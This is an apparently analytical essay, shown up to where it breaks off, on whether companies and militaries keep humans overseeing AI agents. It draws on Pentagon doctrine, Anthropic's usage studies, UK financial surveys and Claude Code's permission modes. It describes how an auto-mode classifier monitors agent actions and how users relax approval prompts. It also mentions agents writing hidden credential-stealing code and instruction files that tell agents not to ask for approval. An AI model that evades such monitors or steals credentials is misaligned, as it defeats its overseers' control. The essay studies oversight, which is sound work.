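A Pentagon directive classifies weapons as semi-autonomous, operator-supervised or autonomous. According to Just Security, the semi-autonomous category roughly matches "human in the loop" and the operator-supervised category is closest to "human on the loop". The directive also covers fully autonomous weapons, so it regulates design and testing more than it guarantees human approval. It excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, although software that attacks computer networks is closer to today's AI agents than a missile is.

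In April 2026, the Pentagon approved but did not publish a new version of its doctrine for choosing targets. Bloomberg saw the document, and its findings appear in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop and foresees a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." Here a buyer is making the sceptics' argument about its own future. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone would raise serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That could be consistent with the doctrine,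 since the official was describing the present.

The policy on autonomous weapons was under revision in 2026. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote that a January memo on military AI had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgement. But the Spanish version of the Bloomberg report, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, describes the policy as still in force after that. It adds that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that President Trump also directed the military and security agencies that month to adopt AI faster. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly responded to the growing military use of AI by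 adding a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force.

The Pentagon also objected when a supplier tried to set limits. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Anthropic reportedly asked how the military had used Claude, after reports that it had played a part in the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon then reportedly asked AI companies to permit "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." Anthropic offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but says the department did not accept.

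On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that Anthropic be designated a "supply chain risk". He quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which Human Rights Watch says agreed to "any lawful use" of its products. BISI's *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic* says that another competitor, xAI, had reportedly already accepted similar terms. This looks like the race sceptics describe, in which a supplier that insists on a restriction loses the customer to one that doesn't.

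However, the dispute was partly about who should decide. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon held that Congress and government agencies should set the limits on its use of AI, without further restrictions from vendors. A buyer can demand that freedom and still keep a person in charge of every strike. Anthropic's objection may also be temporary, since it rests largely on how reliable AI is now and on the lack of proper guardrails.

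### Whether rules can end the race

Narayanan and Kapoor propose countering such races with regulation that makes firms pay for the harm they cause, which raises L for the shop. Suppose a mistake costs the shop $1,000 and its customer $9,000. If checking is only worthwhile when L exceeds $2,500, the shop has no reason to check for that mistake. If the law makes the shop compensate the customer, L rises to $10,000 and checking is worth the cost.

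If a faster rival has already pushed the threshold up to $12,500, however, compensation alone isn't enough. A rule that made every shop check such actions would work better, because customers could no longer avoid the delay by going elsewhere, and c would fall back to $2. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor include both kinds of rule, listing standards, audits and inspections alongside liability. They note that AI in aviation has had to meet existing safety standards, mainly because regulators can penalise companies that fall short.

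Hendrycks agrees with much of this. He wants governments to regulate AI as they do aviation, and notes that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years. But he thinks AI needs rules before disasters happen, whereas aviation's came largely in response to crashes.

Kulveit and colleagues also support laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but expect them to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more money such a law costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it, and nominal review would easily let them obey its wording while ignoring its purpose. Companies that grow rich from AI could also use their wealth to weaken the law. And if only some countries require oversight, the economies where people have the least control may become the most powerful. Both camps therefore think rules can stop a race between firms, but they disagree about whether governments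 will keep those rules once they become expensive.

The reply is weakest for armed forces, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out of their analysis. No regulator can hold two rival states responsible for the risks they impose on everyone else, so the states would have to agree on limits themselves. Hendrycks points out that rival states have done this before, with treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A treaty requiring human approval before a weapon fires might be harder to enforce, because a software change could let the same weapon fire without it.

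## Do agents get less autonomy where the stakes are higher?

Optimists predict that, at any given time, agents have less autonomy in work where mistakes have worse consequences. Sceptics can accept this too, so evidence for it would not settle the dispute. But evidence that riskier uses get as much autonomy or more would be strong evidence against the optimists' view.

The broadest measurement comes from the 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its public API, the service through which other companies build Claude into their own products. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk, where 1 means that an error would have no consequences and 10 means that it could do substantial harm. It also scored each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy. A low score means the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means it was operating independently. Anthropic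 then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores. These are some of the clusters with the highest risk or autonomy:

| What the agents did | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote hidden code to steal the keys that programs use to log in to services | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moved sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieved patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
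| Responded to fires and gave fire safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Installed bug fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Traded cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sent meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Agents handling medical records score much lower on autonomy than agents trading cryptocurrency. This fits the optimists' prediction, since medical records are the riskier work, but the gap may reflect the nature of the tasks more than the caution of the buyers. The medical agents were fetching records for users who asked, and following an explicit request counts as low autonomy even if nobody checks what the agent does. If a receptionist asks for a neighbour's file and the agent displays it immediately, the action still scores low. People often delegate trading for profit, on the other hand, so that they don't have to decide on each trade.

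Anthropic found only a few clusters with both high risk and high autonomy. The riskiest example in the table is also the most autonomous, though Anthropic believes many of its riskiest clusters were security tests, not real attacks.

A shortage of such clusters is weak evidence of caution, because most of the work was low-risk anyway. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 clusters are high-risk and 200 are highly autonomous. If buyers ignored risk, about 10 clusters, or 1%, would be both. To show that buyers are cautious, one would have to find that high autonomy is rarer among the high-risk clusters than among the rest. The examples in the table can't show this, because Anthropic chose them for being extreme in risk or autonomy. Leaving out the many clusters that are low in both makes risk and autonomy look more opposed than they may be.

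### Are the risk scores believable?

Claude rated cryptocurrency trading as less risky than giving fire safety information, which is odd because a bad trade can lose money permanently. The trades may have been small or simulated, since Anthropic can't tell whether anyone executed them. Cryptocurrency trading's average risk score of 2.2 could also include a minority of dangerous calls. For example, the average would be 2.2 if 80 of every 100 calls scored 1 and the other 20 scored 7.

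Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgement instead of defining each point on the scale, and it considers the scores more useful for comparing actions than for measuring any single one. The comparisons may still be biased because Claude judged risk and autonomy from the same material. It might have scored a dangerous action as less risky because a person had to approve it, or as more risky because the agent was working alone. Either tendency would make risk and autonomy appear to rise together, which would hide some of the caution that optimists expect.

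The overall percentages don't show whether agents get less autonomy when the stakes are higher. Anthropic reports that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. It also reports that 0.8% of calls (about 8,000) appeared irreversible and 27% (about 270,000) had no apparent human involvement. Any number of the irreversible calls, from none to all, could be among those with no apparent human involvement. Irreversibility alone is also a poor measure of stakes. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which can't be unsent but usually does little harm.

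The sample also misses much high-stakes work. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. Because Anthropic sampled calls rather than agents, an agent that edits files 500 times is 500 times as likely to appear as one that changes a single prescription. It also excluded clusters with too few calls or customers, so an unusual agent at one power company wouldn't show up.

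Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The study covers only coding, so it doesn't show whether the comparison with medicine, trading and other work has changed.

### Less human involvement in complex tasks

Human involvement was less common on more complex tasks. Anthropic found apparent human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run).

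The drop from 87% to 67% doesn't directly contradict the optimists, because a task's complexity is different from its stakes. A student's compiler may be very complex and harm nobody if it fails, while changing a supplier's bank details is simple but could send a large payment to a thief.

The finding that people oversee agents less on complex tasks is still a problem for the view that oversight rises with the stakes, because its likely causes don't depend on the task being harmless. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more independence. Anthropic's examples of complex work also include finding "zero-day exploits", ways to attack software through flaws its makers don't know about, which can be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands.

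Under the review threshold, L* = c / (p × d), complexity can reduce oversight even when it makes mistakes more likely. The shop's threshold for simple refunds was $250 when 1% of them were wrong. Suppose the agent instead settles complicated disputes with suppliers and gets 3% of them wrong. Each dispute takes a supervisor much longer to check, so a review costs $12 instead of $2, and the supervisor catches only 40% of the errors instead of 80%. The threshold rises to 12 / (0.03 × 0.4), or $1,000. The supervisor would therefore check a $900 refund but not a $900 dispute, even though the agent is three times as likely to get the dispute wrong. If high-stakes work is often complex, the difficulty of checking it could offset some of the extra caution.

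Claude's over-reporting of human involvement may exaggerate the drop between simple and complex tasks. Anthropic gives the example of an agent moderating a user's message, where the record contains a human's words but no human is directing the agent. If such mistakes were more common on simple tasks, the 87% figure for those tasks would be more inflated than the figure for complex ones, and the true gap would be smaller.

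### What British financial firms report

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey, run with another regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in which 118 financial firms rated the materiality, or importance, of each of their uses of AI. These ratings don't rely on Claude's judgement. Firms could consider the number of customers affected, the system's role in business decisions and its possible effect on their solvency. The ratings are closer to the measure of stakes that a fair test needs, because they don't depend on how closely people supervise the system. But they give a lot of weight to the firm's own finances, so a system that could do applicants serious harm by wrongly refusing them loans could still get a low rating.

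The firms rated 62% of their uses as low in materiality, 22% as medium and 16% as high. They reported some automated decision-making in 55% of all uses, but full autonomy in only 2%. This sounds like what optimists predict. However, the Bank of England reports autonomy and materiality separately, and its totals are compatible with very different relationships between them. Out of 1,000 uses, 160 would be high in materiality and 20 fully autonomous, which allows all of these possibilities:

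| How firms might treat full autonomy | Fully autonomous uses among the 160 with high materiality | Fully autonomous uses among the other 840 |
|---|---|---|
| They never allow it where materiality is high | 0 (0%) | 20 (2.4%) |
| They ignore materiality | About 3 (2%) | About 17 (2%) |
| They allow it only where materiality is high | 20 (12.5%) | 0 (0%) |

The last possibility is unlikely, but the totals can't rule it out.

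The design of firms' partly automated systems is a better sign of caution. Of the uses with some automated decision-making, 24% were semi-autonomous, which the Bank of England defines as making a range of decisions alone but with human oversight intended for critical or ambiguous ones. In these systems, about 13% of all uses, oversight is supposed to increase with the stakes of each decision. But the firms were describing how the systems were designed, not how many critical decisions actually reached a person.

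Firms also used newer technology slightly less for important work. They rated 12% of their uses of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, as high in materiality. The Bank of England's totals imply about 17% for other kinds of AI. These figures don't measure how closely firms supervise the models.

The two regulators repeated the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), this time asking about agents. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms responded, but most of the detailed results come from the 105 that completed the full survey. Of these, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported having agents with broad autonomy.

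Both surveys report a figure of 2%, but it measures different things. In 2024 it was the share of AI uses with fully autonomous decision-making, and in 2026 it was the share of firms with broadly autonomous agents. The matching figures therefore don't show that autonomy stayed the same. Legal 500 also warns that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys.

The most direct evidence for the optimists is what firms let agents do. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that firms were willing to use agents for internal productivity, coding assistance and messages to customers. But fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. Optimists predict this kind of difference between types of work, and it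 is a large one for an industry where four fifths of those surveyed already have agents.

However, the firms were describing themselves to their own regulators and may have wanted to look careful. Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, notes that the survey was voluntary, so firms with weak controls could choose not to respond. The percentages also count every firm equally, but Lewis Silkin reports that the ten largest users of AI had 62% of all the high-materiality systems. If one of the two firms with broadly autonomous agents was among those ten, it could account for far more of the risk than the 2% figure suggests.

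Outside suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems but 53% of the highly material ones, and Legal 500 reports that 81% of respondents relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts to control these systems. These figures don't measure autonomy, but they suggest that firms may depend more on other companies' checks for the systems where their own checks would matter most.

### Other surveys of agents in finance

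A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, seems to contradict the British one. It found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, CIO Dive reports. That would mean about 58% of all the firms gave agents autonomy, compared with 2% in the British survey.

The surveys' results probably differ because they counted different things. The British figure is for "broad" autonomy, whereas CIO Dive doesn't explain what the Alliance counted as autonomy. A bank whose agents can look up a customer's balance without asking, but can't move the customer's savings, could truthfully tell the Alliance that its agents have autonomy and tell the Bank of England that they don't have broad autonomy. Nobody can use the 93% to argue that firms are careless with high-stakes work without knowing which actions the agents could take alone.

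*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, covers more countries and draws on 628 organisations, including 203 fintechs (technology companies that offer financial services), 149 traditional financial institutions and 130 regulators. Among the fintechs and traditional institutions, 52% were adopting agents, but more than half of those were still running pilots. Across all types of AI, four of the five most common uses were internal, led by process automation at 79%. Fewer firms used AI to detect fraud (57%) or model credit risk (54%).

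Internal work isn't always low-stakes. Software engineering was the industry's most mature use of AI, and a bank's software may control its payments. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that AI now produces so much code, so quickly, that manual review is becoming less effective. A bank could forbid agents to make payments but let them write its payment software. A survey that classed coding as low-stakes would understate agents' role in high-stakes work.

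The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 55% of financial firms named loss of human oversight as a leading risk, compared with 42% of regulators. If firms cared about oversight only because regulators insisted on it, regulators would probably be the more worried group, so this is some evidence that buyers want control for their own reasons. But firms may worry about losing oversight because they expect competition to force them to give some up, which would also fit the sceptics' view.

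### Lower autonomy or no agents yet

When an agent has no role in high-stakes work, the buyer may have decided to keep it out, not found one that works, or not got round to it. The online shop deliberately gave its agent no tool for changing bank details. Another shop's agent might lack the tool only because engineers are still connecting it to the payment system. Both shops would give the same answer in a survey, although only the first is being cautious.

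*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how teams make these choices. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams that were running agents and surveyed 306 people who build them, 86 of whom had systems in production or in pilot. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most 10 steps before a human intervened. Teams did restrict autonomy, but an agent can pay the wrong supplier in a single step, so a limit on steps doesn't show that they restricted it more when the stakes were higher.

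In interviews, teams told Pan and colleagues that they released agents to their own employees first, because errors there did less damage and people were more available to oversee the work. Agents for outside users typically assisted experts, who made the final check on the output. This is the kind of deliberate caution Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and it affected both where the teams used agents and how closely people supervised them. Even so, 40% of the surveyed systems already mainly served external customers.

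Pan and colleagues also found that about two thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed answers in real time. One team's agent helped doctors get approval from insurers, a process that is slow even without an agent. When users are already willing to wait, a short human check adds little to *c*, the cost of review, and a rival gains less by dropping the check to respond faster.

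Much of this caution may be temporary. Reliability was the teams' biggest difficulty, and Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately limited what their agents could do to keep them controllable. More reliable agents would weaken the reason for those limits. The study's sample was also narrow. The researchers recruited largely through their own networks and conferences, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The participants built agents, so they could describe a system's limits accurately without knowing how a hospital or bank would decide to change them.

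Banks give mixed reasons for holding agents back. At roundtables the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025, participants said that cautious risk departments could delay AI projects. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) lists possible causes, including a shortage of people who understood the technology and a wish to prove to supervisors that the firm was following the rules. Some participants questioned whether this much caution was necessary. A shortage of experts will delay a risky project even if managers are eager to start it, and hiring more experts would end the delay.

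The difficulty of checking an agent's work could have a similar effect. Anthropic points out that people can test software by running it, but checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. It thinks trust could grow more slowly in those fields as a result, but still expects agents to move into riskier and more autonomous work. The FCA's *The Mills Review* describes financial firms as already moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

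The British survey is the best evidence that some of the absence is deliberate, because firms that already used agents elsewhere rarely planned to let them approve customer outcomes, trade or make payments. A test of oversight itself would have to compare how often a person approves a £50 payment and a £50,000 one within firms that do allow agents to do these things. If the under-10% figure refers to the 105 firms that completed the full survey, there are at most ten such firms for each activity, including some that are only planning it.

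## Is AI use moving from assistance to automation?

Sceptics expect buyers to give up control gradually. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports begun in 2025, tracks change over time by sampling how people use Claude and estimating how much of their work they hand over to it.

The index separates augmentation, in which a person works with Claude step by step, from automation, in which the person delegates the whole task. Claude itself reads each sampled conversation and matches it to one of five patterns defined in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026). The examples here show how the patterns might apply to the online shop.

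| Pattern | Group | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a task with little back-and-forth | Asks for a reply to a complaint |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Asks for a reply, then for a shorter one |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Works through the task together with Claude | Drafts a returns policy with Claude, clause by clause |
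| Validation | Augmentation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Writes a reply and asks whether it is clear |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for information or an explanation | Asks how refunds work in another country |

A small change in a conversation can move it from automation to augmentation. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) illustrates a feedback loop, which counts as automation, with a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. If that user also suggested a few phrases, Claude might label the conversation task iteration, which counts as augmentation.

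Automation in this sense needn't involve much independence. Appel and colleagues give the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude few decisions. A person can also still check the output. An employee who asks Claude for a reply to a complaint, reads it and sends it has automated the writing but kept the approval step.

### Chat users since 2025

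The first edition, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), classified 57% of chat conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation. Appel and colleagues later gave 56% and 41% for January 2025, with the rest in neither group. The August 2025 figures below are derived from the changes they describe between August and November. The February 2026 figures come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of the March 2026 edition.

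| Sample of chat conversations | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 53% | 44% |

Automation's share of conversations rose by eight percentage points by August 2025 and then fell by five. Most of the change was in directive conversations. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) described their rise from 27% to 39% as an acceleration, but by November their share had fallen to 32%. Appel and colleagues concluded that the August figure had overstated the speed of the change, but that the underlying trend was still towards automation.

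By February 2026, the evidence for that trend in chat was a net rise of three points, which is small for a measure this imprecise. Between August and November, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 as the model that sorts the conversations. Appel and colleagues say such changes tend to have modest effects, but a modest effect could account for much of a three-point rise. They also suggest that new features, such as memory and file creation, may have encouraged people to collaborate with Claude more.

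An influx of new users can also raise the directive share of conversations, even if nobody changes their habits. In February 2026, 38.1% of newer users' conversations were directive, compared with 29.4% for people who had signed up at least six months earlier, according to Business Data Solutions.

Anthropic treats this result as evidence against its earlier suggestion that experienced users might automate more. The result also weakens the case of sceptics who expect people to delegate more as they get used to AI. But Anthropic (2026) warns in the March edition that early adopters may always have worked differently, and that people who tried Claude and gave up are missing from the data. The pattern may also not hold for agents, since Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent tended to give it more independence.

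### Businesses that build on Claude

Businesses automate more than chat users do. In August 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through its API as automation, compared with about 50% of chat use. In November, Appel and colleagues found that about three quarters of API use was still automated. They classed 64% of API use as directive, twice the share in chat.

Some of this gap may come from how Anthropic records the two kinds of use. A chat transcript can include the whole conversation, but each API record is a single request and response, with nothing linking it to earlier ones. Suppose a supervisor asks for three drafts of a letter and comments on each. In chat, this would be one conversation with obvious human involvement, but through the API it would be three separate records, each of which might look like a fully delegated task.

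Businesses also automated more even though Claude seemed to succeed less often. Claude rated its own work as successful on 49% of API tasks and 67% of chat tasks. Appel and colleagues suggest that chat users may do better because they can clarify and correct as they go. If errors are more common on the API, the review threshold implies that businesses should check more, other things being equal. They may do this checking in their own systems, or the tasks may not matter enough to check.

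Anthropic says the automated share of API use "decreased sharply" in February 2026. The trade publication PPC Land attributes the drop to a shift in how workflows are classified, so it may not mean that businesses automated less of their work. A change in the traffic could also have contributed. Claude Code had come to make up a large share of the API sample, and it splits a coding job into many small requests that Anthropic labels as separate tasks.

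Meanwhile, two kinds of automated work at least doubled their share of API traffic between November and February. One was sales and outreach, such as drafting emails to potential customers. The other was trading and market operations, including monitoring positions and proposing investments. Trading can involve serious losses, so its growth is closer to what sceptics fear than the growth in sales and outreach.

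### Software, finance and health

Appel and colleagues also compared patterns of use across occupations and found that chat's return to augmentation in November 2025 was broad-based, so a change in one field, such as software, doesn't explain it. But their occupational groups are a poor guide to how much control banks and hospitals keep. Anthropic assigns each conversation to the occupation that normally does that kind of task, which may not be the user's own. The healthcare group in chat includes people seeking advice on personal matters, and their conversations don't show whether a hospital lets an agent change prescriptions.

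The samples also leave out some of the most relevant buyers. The chat data come from Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans and mostly reflect consumers. The API data cover only traffic directly through Anthropic, so a bank using Claude through another company's cloud service wouldn't appear.

Appel and colleagues found that computer and mathematical tasks made up 52% of API use and 36% of chat use. The overall figures therefore depend heavily on what programmers do, and a change in finance or health might not show up in them.

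### How the total can mislead

The total share of automation can rise even if no sector automates a larger share of its work. In an economy with only two sectors, software firms might automate 80% of their AI tasks and hospitals 20%. If software firms triple their AI use the next year and hospitals' use stays the same, the total share rises even if both sectors' rates are unchanged.

| Sector | Tasks in year 1 | Automated in year 1 | Tasks in year 2 | Automated in year 2 |
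|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 500 | 400 (80%) | 1,500 | 1,200 (80%) |
| Hospitals | 500 | 100 (20%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 2,000 | 1,300 (65%) |

The total rises from 50% to 65%, although neither sector has changed how it uses AI. If the hospitals had become more cautious and halved their automated share to 10%, the total would still have risen to 62.5%.

Conversely, a real shift towards automation can fail to show up in either of Anthropic's series, and API automation can even fall as people delegate more. Anthropic reports that coding has been moving from collaborative use in chat to more automated use through the API. Suppose chat and the API each handle 1,000 tasks, of which 44% are automated in chat and 75% on the API. Programmers then move 200 typical chat tasks to the API and automate 60% of them there, up from 44%. Chat stays at 44% and the API falls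 to 72.5%, because the new tasks are less automated than those already there, but the automated share across both services rises from 59.5% to 61.1%.

The June 2026 edition separates these two effects by comparing products instead of dates. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. About a third of the difference came from people making different things, and the rest came from people delegating more when they made the same kind of thing. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt.

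The gap was still 0.26 points when both groups used Sonnet models, so a more capable model explains at most part of it. This is better evidence for the sceptics than the chat series. If people delegate more once they have a product designed for delegation, moving from chat to agents will reduce their step-by-step involvement even if their attitude to risk stays the same. But people choose which product to use, and those who open Claude Code to write an article may already have wanted to hand over the whole job.

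Anthropic also says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more of that use now happens in long agent sessions. The June edition gives no new overall split between augmentation and automation, so the chat series ends with an earlier edition.

### Firms that are scaling agents

Surveys of firms can cover agents from any supplier. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents at smaller organisations, the share stayed at about 22%.

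The survey defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own, so the rise does show large firms moving beyond chatbots. But the survey measures how widely firms use agents, not how much the agents may do without approval. If the shop gave its refund agent to every branch but still had a supervisor approve every payment, it would be scaling agents without giving up any control over payments.

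Agents were most common in internal work. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of all respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering, but only 3% in manufacturing. The low manufacturing figure could reflect caution about physical damage, but language-based agents may also be less useful in factories. Technology companies reported the most use of agents of any industry. The survey supports few conclusions about health because only 52 respondents from healthcare providers and insurers could answer the question about agents, so five changed answers would move the result by almost 10 percentage points.

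Tinkoff and colleagues also class 6% of respondents as "high performers", who credit AI with a significant effect on their organisation and at least 5% of its operating profit. In most business functions, these respondents were more than three times as likely as others to report scaling agents. They were also more likely to say that their organisation had decided how and when a human should check a model's output. This supports the optimists' claim that control and commercial success can go together, but there were only 92 high performers and they were describing their own organisations. A firm that has decided when a human should check might also have decided that most outputs don't need it.

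### Checks outside the record

Neither the index nor the McKinsey survey shows what happens to an agent's work after the model produces it. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* notes that people may edit Claude's answers outside the chat window, which would make the true share of augmentation higher than it appears in the transcripts. Businesses may also review Claude's work outside the API. When Claude proposes an investment, the API record could look the same whether a trader studies the proposal or a program immediately places the order.

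Firms may also move the checking to someone else. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. If the shop's customer-service staff stopped editing each reply and one employee instead checked a sample every evening, the transcripts would show more automation but not the new checks.

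Those inspections might still cover less than the old edits did. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to make the agents' work visible and by monitoring the systems that ran them, which moved them from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Anthropic is an unusually heavy user of its own product, so other firms may not be close to this point. But if the agents' output doubled, reading all of it would take non-technical staff the whole week, and they would have to leave some of it unread however cautious they were.

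These measures also don't account for the stakes. Requests to translate a birthday message and a medicine's dosage instructions would both count as directive. If people automated more birthday messages and fewer dosage instructions, the share of automation could rise even as people controlled high-stakes work more closely.

Anthropic's closest measure of a task's importance is the wage of the people who normally do it. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had about 1.5 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that people stay involved in more valuable work. But the extra turns may only mean that those tasks take longer. Wages are also a poor measure of stakes, since a low-paid care worker who gives a patient the wrong medicine can do more harm than a highly paid marketing manager who chooses a bad slogan.

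## Why software developers turned off approval prompts

Coding agents give a more direct record of human approval because their makers can see when an agent asks for permission and how users answer. Suppose a programmer at the online shop asks a coding agent to fix a fault in the checkout page. The agent reads the code, edits some files, runs tests and perhaps installs new software. A permission prompt is an approval gate on one of these steps. It shows the programmer the proposed action and waits for a yes or no.

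Claude Code has six permission modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out in detail.

| Mode | What Claude can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files |
| Plan | Explore the code and propose a plan, but not edit anything until the user approves it |
| Accept edits | Read and edit the project's files, and run common file commands |
| Don't ask | Only what the user has approved in advance |
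| Auto | Nearly everything, with a second AI model checking the riskier actions |
| Bypass | Nearly everything, with no such check |

Developers also have other controls. They can run an agent in a sandbox, which limits what it can reach, and colleagues often review the code it writes before customers use it.

### Users relaxed the prompts first

When Anthropic published its study of agent autonomy in February 2026, Claude Code still started in Manual mode by default. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

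Individual users may not have doubled their use of auto-approval. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each action to monitoring Claude and stepping in when needed. But a turn can include more actions when nobody has to approve them, so experienced users could interrupt more turns and still interrupt less often per action. For example, if a beginner interrupts five of 100 turns and each turn has 10 actions, that is one interruption every 200 actions. If an expert interrupts nine of 100 turns with 30 actions each, that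 is about one every 333.

Users also often interrupted Claude for reasons that had little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Even a watchful user may not step in before Claude deletes something.

By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Almost half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. Some users may also have loosened oversight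 without noticing. Sanko and Tian (2026) estimate in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* that about one in 17 shared instruction files for agents contains a line that loosens oversight.

When prompts did appear, users approved 97% of them. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't mean that users weren't really reviewing them. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. The two rates don't measure the same thing, because a user can reject a plan that seems safe if a different approach would be better. Still, the rejections show that Claude Code's users push back when a decision seems worth their attention. Reading a plan also takes less effort than reading every command that follows from it.

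### People compared with a classifier

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a check by a second AI model, called a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude can read files and edit the project without this check, partly because developers can review the edits later. The classifier judges most other actions, using only the user's messages and the actions Claude has taken or proposed. It doesn't see Claude's explanations, so Claude can't use them to persuade it to allow a bad action. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

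To compare this system with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

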